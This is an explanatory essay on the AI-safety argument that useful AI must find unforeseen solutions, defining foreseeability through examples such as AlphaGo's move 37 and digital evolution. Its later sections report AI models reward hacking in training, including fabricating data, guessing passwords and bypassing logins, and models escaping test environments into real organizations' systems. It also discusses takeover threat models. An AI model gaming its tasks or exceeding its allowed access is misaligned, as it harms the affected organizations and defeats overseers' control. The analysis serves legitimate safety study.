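# Foreseeable to Whom: What Counts as an Anticipated Solution in AI Safety Arguments

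## The argument that useful AI must find solutions nobody foresaw

The usefulness-danger argument in AI safety holds that nobody can make a powerful AI harmless simply by keeping it limited. The reasoning is roughly that an AI useful enough to transform the world would have to find solutions nobody foresaw, that such an AI could also find harmful options nobody foresaw, and that people do not guard against what they have not thought of. The writer most closely associated with the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. His main statement of it is "AGI Ruin", a June 2022 essay that MIRI hosts on its website.

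Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and reason in roughly as many domains as people can. The essay is a numbered list of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting such a system to kill everyone if people build it with anything like present methods. Most of the argument linking usefulness to danger is in items 5 to 7 and 28 to 30, which rest on a few ideas from his earlier writing.

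### An AI as a search over options

Yudkowsky thinks of a capable AI as a search process. He explained this at length to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, in a written conversation that Ngo and Yudkowsky held in September 2021. The system considers a possible output. It uses a model of the world to work out what result the output would lead to, gives that result a score, and moves on to another candidate. What it finally puts out is the best-scoring candidate it has found. Yudkowsky did not write this as a formula, but it fits on one line:

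x* = argmax S(R(x)), for x in X

Here X is the set of options, R(x) is the predicted result of option x, S is the score, and x* is the option whose predicted result scores highest. An *option* is anything the system could do, whether or not it serves the task. A *solution* is a way of achieving a stated task, described at a stated level of detail.

The score depends only on the result, so a method everybody expected and one nobody had considered score the same if they lead to equally good results. Yudkowsky made this point as early as 2008 in *Dreams of Friendliness*, warning that a superintelligence would look for other causal pathways to its goals "than the ones you had in mind".

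Yudkowsky told Ngo that "it is the search itself that is dangerous", once it is strong enough, even without malice. He suggested picturing a malfunctioning time machine instead of a mind. The machine emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. If killing its operators leads to more paperclips, it emits outputs that kill them, without thinking at all. Ngo proposed a system that only writes plans for people to read. Yudkowsky replied that the plans would still come from the same search, so calling them plans made them no safer. He granted that a planner that optimized only for hypothetical situations might be somewhat less dangerous, though he thought its design would be very close to that of a planner for real ones.

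Yudkowsky argued that an ability to find useful things brings with it an ability to find harmful ones. His stock example is a system that drives red cars. Its makers may be able to train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they cannot make it good at driving red cars and incapable of driving blue ones, because the two problems have too much in common. Ngo doubted that the example carries over to science. He said evolution shaped human brains for gaining power far more than for doing research, so a machine trained on research might become very good at it while remaining poor at pursuing goals in the world. Yudkowsky partly agreed about mathematics. He thought a system might prove theorems beyond human reach by combining many shallow patterns with a deep search, but he objected that nobody knew how to use such a system to save the world.

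An AI also does not have to be cleverer than people to surprise them. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, discussed agents whose possible strategies people cannot hold in their minds. The classic case is a smarter agent, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as it did. But a system that is less competent than people overall might also surprise them by searching a region they find hard to think about. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, people can check every possibility, so even a perfect player cannot surprise them. The argument is therefore strongest in rich domains, such as engineering or human psychology.

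### Safe but useless

One response is to weaken the system until it cannot find anything dangerous. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Safe but useless*, compared this to making safety scissors. People who try hard enough can still hurt themselves with scissors barely sharp enough to cut paper. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber makes the scissors safe, but then they no longer cut paper. They might still cut clay, but that only helps if somebody can name something very useful to do by cutting clay.

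Yudkowsky's AI version is a superintelligence whose only output is a single yes-or-no bit. A "yes" means that a separate program has verified its proof that a given theorem follows from the standard axioms of set theory. The superintelligence could withhold a "yes", but it could hardly use one bit to talk its operators into releasing it. However, nobody knows how to save the world by sometimes learning that a theorem is provable.

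A system of this kind is *passively safe*, meaning it is too weak to do serious harm whatever its goals. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky contrasts passive safety with a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its operators actively maintain the design properties that prevent a meltdown. He thinks any AI strong enough to matter would also need active maintenance to stay safe.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what counts as useful. Yudkowsky does not deny that plenty of passively safe software is useful in the ordinary sense, but his standard for usefulness is much higher.

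### The pivotal act

That standard is the *pivotal act*, an action large enough to stop others from building an AI that destroys the world. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, from a wiki Yudkowsky contributed to, defines the term more broadly as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which a few aces stand for superintelligences, some good and some disastrous. Most achievements are ordinary cards, and the dealing continues after them. A pivotal act drastically changes the odds, for instance by raising the share of good aces from 10% to 90%.

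Few achievements would settle how to make advanced AI safe. One candidate is copying human researchers into computers and running them thousands of times faster, so that they have centuries to work on the problem. Curing cancer would not settle it, and neither would proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that builds self-replicating nanomachines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He offers this as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would require, and does not recommend doing it.

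Others in the field reject the whole idea. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to the essay in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), arguing that AI systems that do what their makers want could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing safety research and demonstrating the risk convincingly, rather than through one decisive act. Andrew Critch, in *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), proposed spreading the change of course over many people and institutions, which he thought would be harder to coordinate but carry less extreme risks. MIRI's own emphasis has also shifted. Its *The Problem* (2025) calls on governments to halt AI development, which people could do without any AI. If any of these routes is open, the tasks a useful AI must perform may be much more modest than destroying all GPUs.

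### What "AGI Ruin" adds

Items 5 to 7 combine the safe-but-useless trade-off with the pivotal act. In item 5 Yudkowsky writes that building a weak, safe system solves nothing, because someone else will later be able to build a stronger one. He says a sponge is passively safe, but building one does not stop a careless competitor (his example is Facebook's AI laboratory) from destroying the world six months later. In item 6 he concludes that success means getting an AI to perform some very large task safely.

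In item 7, Yudkowsky denies that there is any "pivotal weak use", meaning something an AI could do to stop every other developer while it was still too weak to be dangerous. He argues that if people could already stop the others, they would not need to wait for AI. They cannot, because the others are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. Anyone who turns to an AI for this is therefore relying on a system that can "do things you could not figure out how to do yourself".

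The idea that useful AI must find unforeseen solutions rests on this step, which is open to question. People may fail to do something because they lack the time, money or workers, even when they have the idea. An AI could then help by carrying out a familiar plan faster. Christiano expects something like this in safety research. He thinks that before AI systems become catastrophically dangerous, they will greatly accelerate the work by generating ideas and finding problems with them. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that no familiar plan, however fast it is carried out, amounts to a pivotal act.

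Items 28 to 30 are about checking what the AI proposes. Yudkowsky writes in item 28 that the system will search parts of the option space that people do not, and that "we can't foresee all its options". He adds in item 29 that its outputs take effect through the real world, much of which people do not understand. He concludes that people cannot tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good.

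In item 30 Yudkowsky applies this to the pivotal act. He says the AI will be making plans that "we wouldn't be able to make ourselves", so it must know at least one fact that people did not, which is that this particular sequence of actions leads to the world they want. He infers that people who lacked that fact cannot work out everything else the sequence will do. In his view, no output is both powerful enough to be pivotal and simple enough for people to check before using it. Christiano thinks this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because he finds that checking a proposal is much easier than coming up with it in almost every field of research and development.

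### The argument as numbered premises

Yudkowsky does not set the argument out step by step. The following version is a reconstruction:

1. Transformative tasks need unforeseen solutions.
2. A system that finds unforeseen useful solutions can find unforeseen harmful options.
3. Precautions stop only foreseen options.

Therefore a system that can carry out transformative tasks is dangerous.

A *precaution* is a measure that people take to prevent harmful options. It may block a whole class of options without listing the members.

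The words "options" and "foresee" come from Yudkowsky's item 28. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* also includes devising strategies "we didn't foresee in advance" among the abilities that might make an AI powerful enough to need special safety work. But "transformative", "unforeseen solutions" and "precautions" do not occur in the six items. Premise 1 replaces his pivotal act with transformative tasks, which makes it bolder because it then covers tasks such as curing cancer, which most people would consider transformative. Premise 2 is close to his item 8, the one with the red and blue cars, where he writes that the best algorithms for tasks we want done "readily generalize to problems we'd rather the AI not solve".

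Premise 3, that precautions stop only foreseen options, is the furthest from his text. The closest match is Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, which describes an AI with the goal of making people happy. It plans to give them heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. As the AI becomes more capable, it turns to cocaine, then to a new drug that nobody has listed, then to paying humans to administer the heroin. After each penalty, the best remaining option is the one most similar to the forbidden option that the penalty's wording just fails to cover. For this to happen, according to the article, the system must be searching for whatever meets its criterion, the domain must be too rich for people to describe all the neighbouring options, and the programmers must have failed to specify completely what they value.

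The article also recommends, as a remedy, letting the AI act only within categories that people have positively approved. That would rule out options nobody had thought of, so Yudkowsky does not hold premise 3 in its unqualified form. Christiano went further in a comment on the article, taking the difficulty as a reason to abandon designs that maximize an explicit goal and patch it with penalties.

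A system that can find a harmful option will not necessarily take it. Yudkowsky argues separately that it would do so by default, chiefly because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. Without those arguments, the conclusion that the system is "dangerous" can only mean that, like a nuclear core, it stays harmless for as long as something other than weakness keeps it so.

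This argument is only one part of the case for expecting disaster. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard version of that case, with premises and a conclusion, MIRI's Rob Bensinger answered with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). His five premises, none of which mentions foresight, concern the goals that AI systems would have, how capable developers would make them, and how unprepared the world is. Bensinger added that people's actual reasons are probabilistic and draw on many lines of evidence, rather than forming a crisp deduction.

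### Unforeseen by whom?

The sentence "the solution was unforeseen" is neither true nor false until somebody names an *observer*, the person or group whose foresight is in question. Suppose a homeowner has a sagging kitchen floor and expects the contractor to tear it up. The contractor instead crawls underneath, raises the main beam with a jack and sets a steel post beneath it. The owner did not foresee this solution, but another builder who knew only that the floor sagged would have guessed it.

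*AGI Ruin* does not specify who could not have worked out the solution. It uses "you" in item 7, "we" in item 28, and both "we" and "humans" in item 30. These words could refer to the operators of one system, the experts in a field, or everyone alive. Yudkowsky was more explicit in 2015, when he defined an agent as uncontainable in a particular domain and "relative to us". He wrote that a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, although the same novice can be sure that it will not reach out and upset the pieces.

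The choice of observer affects the logic as well as the wording. If premise 1 is true only of solutions that surprised the designers, and premise 3 only of options that no human could have thought of, the two do not combine into an argument. Four senses of "foreseen" are in play:

- A solution is *designer-expected* if the people who built or deployed the system thought of it beforehand.
- It is *expert-predictable* if competent people in the domain, answering beforehand, give it at least a stated probability.
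- It is *humanly conceivable* if some human could think of it and grasp it, given stated time and aids.
- It is *recognizable on inspection* if the observer, on seeing it before anyone uses it, can tell that it works, as an 11th-century householder in Yudkowsky's example could not with a sketch of an air conditioner.

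## Defining "foreseeable" so that it can be tested

To find out whether a solution was foreseeable, somebody has to question the observer beforehand, and the answer depends on how they ask. A usable definition therefore needs six parts. A solution is *foreseeable* to an observer if, at a given time, with given information and a given amount of effort, the observer would give a probability of at least e that the system will use a solution fitting a given description. In symbols:

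P(d; O, t, I, r) ≥ e

Here d is the description, O the observer, t the time, I the information, r the effort and e the threshold.

The homeowner with the sagging kitchen floor makes a simple example, with invented figures. On the morning of the repair, the owner knows only that the floor sags. After a minute's thought, the owner gives a 2% chance that the contractor will jack up the main beam and set a steel post beneath it. If e is 10%, this repair was not foreseeable to the owner. Changing one part and leaving the other five alone can reverse that:

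- Observer: another builder, with the same facts and the same minute to think, might say 60%.
- Time: ten years later, after learning how old houses behave, the same owner might say 30%.
- Information: an owner who hears that the boards are sound and the main beam has sunk might say 40%.
- Effort: an owner who spends an hour thinking about what holds a floor up might say 15%.
- Description: the owner might give 25% to "the contractor props the floor up from below", which also covers timber props and brick piers.
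- Threshold: if e is 1%, the owner's original 2% is enough.

Time and information overlap, so time here means the observer's general knowledge at a given date, and information means the facts about the particular case.

A coarser description is always at least as probable as an exact one, because every repair that fits the exact description also fits the coarse one. "The contractor does something that fixes the floor" is nearly certain, but it would not help anyone who needed to know whether to clear the crawl space. The right amount of detail depends on how people want to use the forecast. Someone fitting a lock only has to foresee that a burglar will try the door, not which tool the burglar will bring.

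### Thinking of a solution and finding it likely

A solution is *foreseen* if the observer thought of it beforehand, whereas foreseeability depends on what the observer would have said under stated conditions. An owner who never thought about the floor foresaw nothing, even if an hour's effort would have been enough to find the solution. Conversely, an engineer may think of a way for a machine to fail, estimate its probability at one in a million and forget about it. The engineer foresaw the failure, but it was not foreseeable to that engineer at any ordinary probability threshold. People seldom prepare for things they have dismissed, which is a reason to define the term this way even though it sounds odd in everyday English.

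Thinking of a solution unprompted is also different from rating it likely when somebody else suggests it. An owner asked how the contractor will fix the floor may never mention a jack, but may say "quite possibly" when asked whether the contractor might use one. The second question contains the idea, so it changes the owner's information.

The test can be open or closed. In an open test, people write down every solution they can think of, with a probability for each and a remainder for "something else". In a closed test, they rate a prepared list of solutions, preferably with some false leads mixed in. A group of experts could do well on the closed test and badly on the open one, which would suggest that none of them would have raised the danger, though they would have taken it seriously if someone else had.

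### Predicting the result but not the moves

An observer can be confident about a coarse description of what a system will do while having little idea of the exact details. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is a well-known example. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, it evaluated 200 million positions per second, lost a match to world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and beat him a year later. Its programmers could not have said which moves it would make. But as Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out, they knew it would try to win and could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

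*Vingean unpredictability* means that people cannot predict exactly what an agent smarter than they are will do in a given domain, though they may have a good idea of how things will turn out. The name comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a person with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story.

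Arbital illustrates the idea with a thought experiment in which Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer gives each of them a 5% probability. Another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the observer's probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, the observer should expect to do worse than before, because Deep Blue has probably seen something good. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a bad move.

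So nobody can work out an observer's forecast of the result from their forecasts of single moves. This would be possible if the observer could trace every line of play to its end, but people cannot do that. Foreseeability therefore has to be tested separately at each level of description that matters.

Vingean unpredictability is one source of *cognitive uncontainability*, the inability to hold all of an agent's possible strategies in mind. In a stronger form, people also would not recognize a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Systems less capable than people can be uncontainable too, and Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be seen as examples of this. Surprise is therefore weak evidence that a system is clever, since RandomBlue, which picks its chess moves at random, would surprise people all the time.

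Arbital counts a domain as rich enough for uncontainability if more computing power keeps yielding improvements on the best solution so far. This excludes tic-tac-toe. It also excludes a problem with one excellent solution among countless equally bad ones, because a smarter searcher might be no better than a person at finding it. But even a simple game is played in a complicated world. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that turns its own transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent, which a list of the possible moves on the board would not have covered.

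### Solutions that follow from known facts

One reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that people could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by carrying out its computations by hand. This is possible in principle, but a person who checked one position per second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of the machine's work. Deep Blue's moves followed entirely from its program and the position on the board, so the programmers had all the information they needed to predict them, but not the time to work through it.

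The same is true of any solution that follows logically from facts people already know. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, gives the example of the digit of pi at decimal place 10^100. Mathematics already fixes this digit, but someone who knows only that it is odd would reasonably give a one-in-five chance to each of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. MacFie treats such a probability as the odds at which the person would bet, which depend on the computing resources available to them.

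Probabilities of this kind can also change in stages as an observer puts in more work. In *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, Barak considers a network of points in which lines join some of the pairs. A *clique* is a group of points in which every pair is joined. The observer has the whole network, knows the size of its largest clique, and wants to know whether a particular point, say number 17, is in it. The size Barak chooses is about 91 for a network of 10,000 points.

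The network determines whether point 17 belongs to the clique, so an observer with unlimited time would give a probability of 0 or 1. An observer with little time might start at 91 in 10,000, or just under 1%, and then count the lines at point 17. If there are fewer than 90, the point cannot belong to the clique. If there are somewhat more than average, the probability goes up. Counting triangles would refine the estimate further. Each step uses only information that was in the network from the start. The definition therefore keeps effort separate from information, because giving people all the relevant facts does not make every consequence of those facts foreseeable to them.

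MacFie also argues that it makes little sense to assess a method of assigning these probabilities on a single question, because a method that happened to produce the right answer would look perfect. The remedy is to ask many questions and use a scoring rule under which people do best by stating their real probabilities. Similarly, a panel that correctly guesses one of an AI's solutions has not shown that it can foresee the AI's solutions in general.

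### AlphaGo's move 37

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, in four of five games in Seoul. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game has become the standard example of an AI finding something that no human would have considered.

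Lee had just placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right edge of the board. AlphaGo put a black stone diagonally next to it, on the fifth line at P10. After the match, Google reported that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing this move.

*Surprisal* expresses a probability p in bits, as −log2(p), so each halving of p adds one bit. Move 37 has a surprisal of about 13.3 bits, slightly more than a fair coin landing heads 13 times in a row.

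The "human" here is a composite of many players. According to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, an encyclopedia article, DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate about 30 million moves from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS, an online Go server. Google's *AlphaGo* adds that the program learned to predict the human move 57% of the time. The 1 in 10,000 is therefore an estimate of how often strong online players would choose the move. The definition instead uses the probability that some observer would have given beforehand to AlphaGo choosing it. The closest evidence for that probability is how professionals reacted on the day.

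*Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post written during the match, says that Michael Redmond, an English-language commentator and professional of the top rank (9 dan), thought P7 would be a more normal reply and took P10 for a transmission error. Lee used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes to answer. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) cites a *Wired* report that the European champion Fan Hui called the move "not a human move". On the Go forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a player mentioned hearing that a move, possibly this one, had made several Chinese professionals laugh.

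Opinions changed quickly. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), posted during the match, reports that Redmond called the game beautiful and innovative. Lee said that he had thought of AlphaGo as a mere machine for calculating probabilities, but that after seeing this move he thought AlphaGo was surely creative. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, still calls the move decisive. He writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win.

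This probably gives the move too much credit. In the forum thread *What was so great about Move 37*, the main developer of KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, reported that modern programs' evaluations of the position change little over those few moves, that Lee's reply was fine, and that AlphaGo had other moves about as good. The Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed the defeat on Lee's late mistakes, made when he was short of time. So move 37 was good and very surprising, but it did not decide the game. We can't infer much about what a solution achieved from how unlikely it seemed.

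Whether a move counts as foreseeable depends on how it is described. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is for the exact move. Described more coarsely, move 37 was a shoulder hit, a well-known technique in which a player puts a stone diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Playing it so far from the edge in that position was odd. If strong players had given a 3% chance (an invented figure) to a shoulder hit somewhere on the board, the surprisal would be only about 5 bits. With e at 1%, the move would then be foreseeable as a shoulder hit but unforeseeable as P10. The description also includes the timing. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) found that KataGo would have made one more exchange first and then played the same move.

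Lowering the threshold e far enough makes any legal move foreseeable. A low threshold can also make a move foreseeable to a beginner but not to experts. In the Go example, about 325 points were open before move 37. A beginner who knew only the rules and guessed blindly would give each of them a probability of about 0.3%, roughly 30 times the estimate for strong players. With e at 0.1%, move 37 was foreseeable only to the beginner, because experience had taught the experts to rule it out. A sensible threshold has to be well above the probability that blind guessing would give.

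**Observer.** KataGo's developer reported that a recent version of its network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, a surprisal of 2 bits, which makes it an obvious candidate to that observer. Top professionals can also differ from one another. Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that he had been expecting AlphaGo's move 102 in the first game, but that it clearly surprised Lee.

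What counts as foreseeable depends on the date, since professionals' expectations shifted within about a year. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) described an early corner invasion that textbooks had long discouraged. AlphaGo played it in a new form, and at least one professional had already tried it in an official game. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's best players, had won a tournament game with another AlphaGo line that most players would not have considered. Neither was move 37, but they show how quickly experts can accept an idea they used to reject. KataGo's developer thinks that professionals who practise with today's programs could have a different feel for positions like the one in the second game.

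Whether Move 37 was foreseeable depends on what information the observer had. What people knew about AlphaGo suggested that it would not play such a move. Redmond had found its openings against Fan Hui, in October 2015, too orthodox, and had seen nothing original in its first game against Lee. Knowing how DeepMind built the program would not have been enough either. Bailey notes in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that training involves several sources of randomness, so two AlphaGos built to the same design might not both play the move. But someone with a copy of the trained program could have run it from the same position and would quite likely have predicted the move.

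**Effort.** Redmond learned from the programmers that AlphaGo initially put the move at about one in ten thousand, on the edge of what it would search, and made it the first choice after analysing the variations. It is less clear whether more thought would have led a professional to the move. KataGo's developer doubts that calculation alone could find it, because there are no sharp tactics to solve. The difficulty is judging whether the resulting position will be good over the next 50 to 100 moves.

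Lee's own play is the best evidence that a "1 in 10,000" move can be within human reach. In the fourth game he played a brilliant move 78 and went on to win. Google also estimated the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

### Which senses imply which

The four senses of "foreseen" are easier to compare if the solution and its description stay the same. In the definition of "humanly conceivable", to *grasp* a solution means to understand what it consists of, not necessarily to know that it works. The definition must also allow at least the time and aids that the designers or experts had. Under these conditions, only two of the twelve possible implications from one sense to another hold, and one of those has an exception.

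| If a solution is… | is it also… | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| designer-expected | expert-predictable? | No | A team can build a secret opening into a Go program that outside professionals would never guess. |
| designer-expected | humanly conceivable? | Yes | The designers are human, and they thought of it. |
| designer-expected | recognizable on inspection? | No | Designers may expect a program to propose a certain molecule and still need a trial to learn whether it cures anyone. |
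| expert-predictable | designer-expected? | No | A Go professional may expect a move that never occurred to the program's builders. |
| expert-predictable | humanly conceivable? | Usually | It holds if the experts name the solution themselves. On a list that a computer made, they may rate highly something no human would have come up with. |
| expert-predictable | recognizable on inspection? | No | Chemists may give ten molecules a 10% chance each of being the program's choice and be unable to tell by looking whether any of them works. |
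| humanly conceivable | designer-expected? | No | Somebody outside the team may think of a solution that nobody on the team considered. |
| humanly conceivable | expert-predictable? | No | Lee Sedol thought of move 78, which hardly any strong player would have been expected to choose. |
| humanly conceivable | recognizable on inspection? | No | Someone could imagine a blueprint by chance and not see that it works. |
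| recognizable on inspection | designer-expected? | No | Designers can check a finished sudoku without having solved it beforehand. |
| recognizable on inspection | expert-predictable? | No | Nobody would give a particular 50-digit number much chance of being a factor of a larger one, but a single division confirms it. |
| recognizable on inspection | humanly conceivable? | No | With a lifetime and no computer, a person could check the two prime factors of a 600-digit number but could not find them. |

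## What the system's designers expected

The belief that a machine can do only what its makers tell it to is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She denied that the engine could originate anything, writing, "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform" (quoted in Riedl, *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, 2014).

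In the 1950 paper that introduced the Turing test, Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's claim that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. He recast it as the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated too little or too hastily. He thought people overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, knew its code but could not foresee all its moves.

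Turing expected critics to say that the machine deserved no credit for such surprises. They would have had a point, since a pocket calculator surprises anyone who guesses the answer to a long multiplication wrong. Two groups of researchers later tried to specify which surprises should count.

### The emergence test

Artificial life is a field in which researchers build systems that imitate living things, such as simulated insects and small robots. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), complained that their colleagues called a behavior "emergent" whenever it surprised them. They proposed three conditions for using the word:

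1. **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language L1.
2. **Observation.** The observer is fully aware of the design, but describes the overall behavior of the running system in a language L2.
3. **Surprise.** L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between the interactions in L1 and the behavior in L2 is not obvious to the observer, who therefore feels surprise.

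The designer and the observer may be the same person. One example is Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells. When it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left, and on a white cell it paints the cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant builds a "highway", a repeating strip that extends forever in one direction. The rules contain nothing about a highway, so the ant passes the test. By contrast, a robot programmed to seek walls and avoid obstacles ends up following walls. It fails the test because anyone who knows about the first two behaviors can easily work out the third.

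One objection is that surprise depends on the observer and wears off. Ronald and colleagues give the example of simulated birds that flock convincingly by following three simple steering rules. This was a clear case of emergence in 1987, but computer animators have since used the technique so widely that it might fail the test today. The researchers accept this because they think the question of emergence does not arise without an observer. They judge surprise by how hard the observer has to work to connect the rules with the behavior, because people are too easily surprised for a moment's amazement to be enough. They add that experimenters could write down their expectations before the run, which would also make it possible to check what designers expected.

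But a system can pass the test without producing an unexpected result. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, imagine an engineer who uses simulated evolution to produce a robot that clears litter from office floors. The robot picks up 72% of the items, and the customer is delighted. The engineer intended the robot to clean, but cannot fully explain how it does so. They call this "unsurprising surprise". They also count handwriting-recognition neural networks as emergent, because nobody can fully explain the networks' answers to new inputs, or predict them without doing the exact computation. Today's large AI models are also neural networks, so the test cannot distinguish them from a handwriting recognizer of the 1990s.

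### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, wanted a replacement for the Turing test, which they thought encouraged programmers to trick the judges. An artificial agent A, designed by a human H, passes their test if and only if:

1. A produces an output o.
2. The output results from processes that A can repeat.
3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o by appeal to A's architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

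The second condition, which *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) gives in this form, rules out what Vice calls a hardware fluke. The third, which *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) gives most fully, is the hardest to meet. In its defense, Marks points out in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test* that programs often produce results nobody anticipated, but a program passes only if its programmer still cannot explain the result afterwards. Deep Blue would presumably fail, because its programmers could explain any move afterwards by pointing to the positions it had searched and the scores it had given them.

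Riedl reports the objection that no machine can pass, because anyone with the resources to build A could explain its output given enough time. If A learns from data, they could work out which data led to the output. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) suggests in partial reply that models trained to generate text or images without supervision come closer to passing, since they have no expert behind each output. One could also reply that the third condition gives H only H's own resources, whereas the objection assumes as much time as H needs. Perhaps no program passes if H has unlimited time, but many might if H has a week. The test therefore needs to specify an amount of effort, as does the definition of "foreseeable".

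Riedl dropped the designer from the test. In his version, a human judge sets constraints on a work, such as a story, and the agent has to meet them.

Neither test measures whether the designers expected a solution. Designers may be surprised by a result that takes them five minutes to explain, or go years without being able to explain one they hoped for.

### Surprises from digital evolution

Researchers in digital evolution copy programs or simulated creatures with random changes, score the copies, and breed from those that score best. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked others in the field for stories of results that had surprised them. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, some from the early 1990s. The collection is a selection of "greatest hits", so it shows that such surprises happen but not how often.

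In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that could move across simulated ground. He scored each one by its average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some turned somersaults to travel further. Falling could score well because if a pole 20 metres tall (an invented figure) topples, its midpoint moves about 10 metres sideways, which averages 1 metre per second without any walking. A mechanical engineer would probably have thought of this if Sims had asked how a creature might score well without walking. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

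The same kind of trick later surprised Krcah, a researcher building on Sims's work. Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, so he scored them by the height of their centre of gravity, but some became motionless towers. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground, and some creatures appeared to jump almost ten times better than before. They were long poles with heavy heads, which fell head first and swung their feet into the air.

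Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs. After he changed the inputs to match the normal environment, the programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying, but only some of the time, so a fast program had a fair chance of looking slow during the test. An experienced software tester might well have warned him about the fixed inputs, but the second adaptation is harder to predict.

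Adrian Thompson's result would probably have surprised specialists as well. He expected to get a circuit on a reconfigurable chip that could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations he had one that did so perfectly. But it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on peculiarities of that particular chip, neither of which he had expected. When he disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, it performed worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a subtle electromagnetic coupling that a human designer would not have considered.

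These verdicts about specialists were made after the fact, since the researchers did not ask any specialists beforehand. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. They also found that expertise can make a solution harder to anticipate. When Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, the high-scoring layouts were chaotic piles that an expert dismissed as impossible. Lehman and colleagues think some solutions seem so ridiculous to experts that the experts don't think to rule them out.

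Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a recent example when it examined its own training in September 2026. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Some of Anthropic's tasks used mock websites or applications and had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The designers wanted models to use the software properly, but the models sometimes made up data, guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other accounts or bypassed logins, reasoning that this was acceptable in a simulation. One model, Claude Mythos 5, did this in about one in 4,000 training episodes.

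The designers presumably did not notice the flaws when they built the tasks, but a specialist would not have been very surprised that the models exploited them. In 2018, Lehman and colleagues had already linked their anecdotes to *reward hacking*, the safety researchers' term for raising a score without doing the intended job.

### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. A later search found a fourth, from January 2026. In all, the incidents involved four models and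 seven runs.

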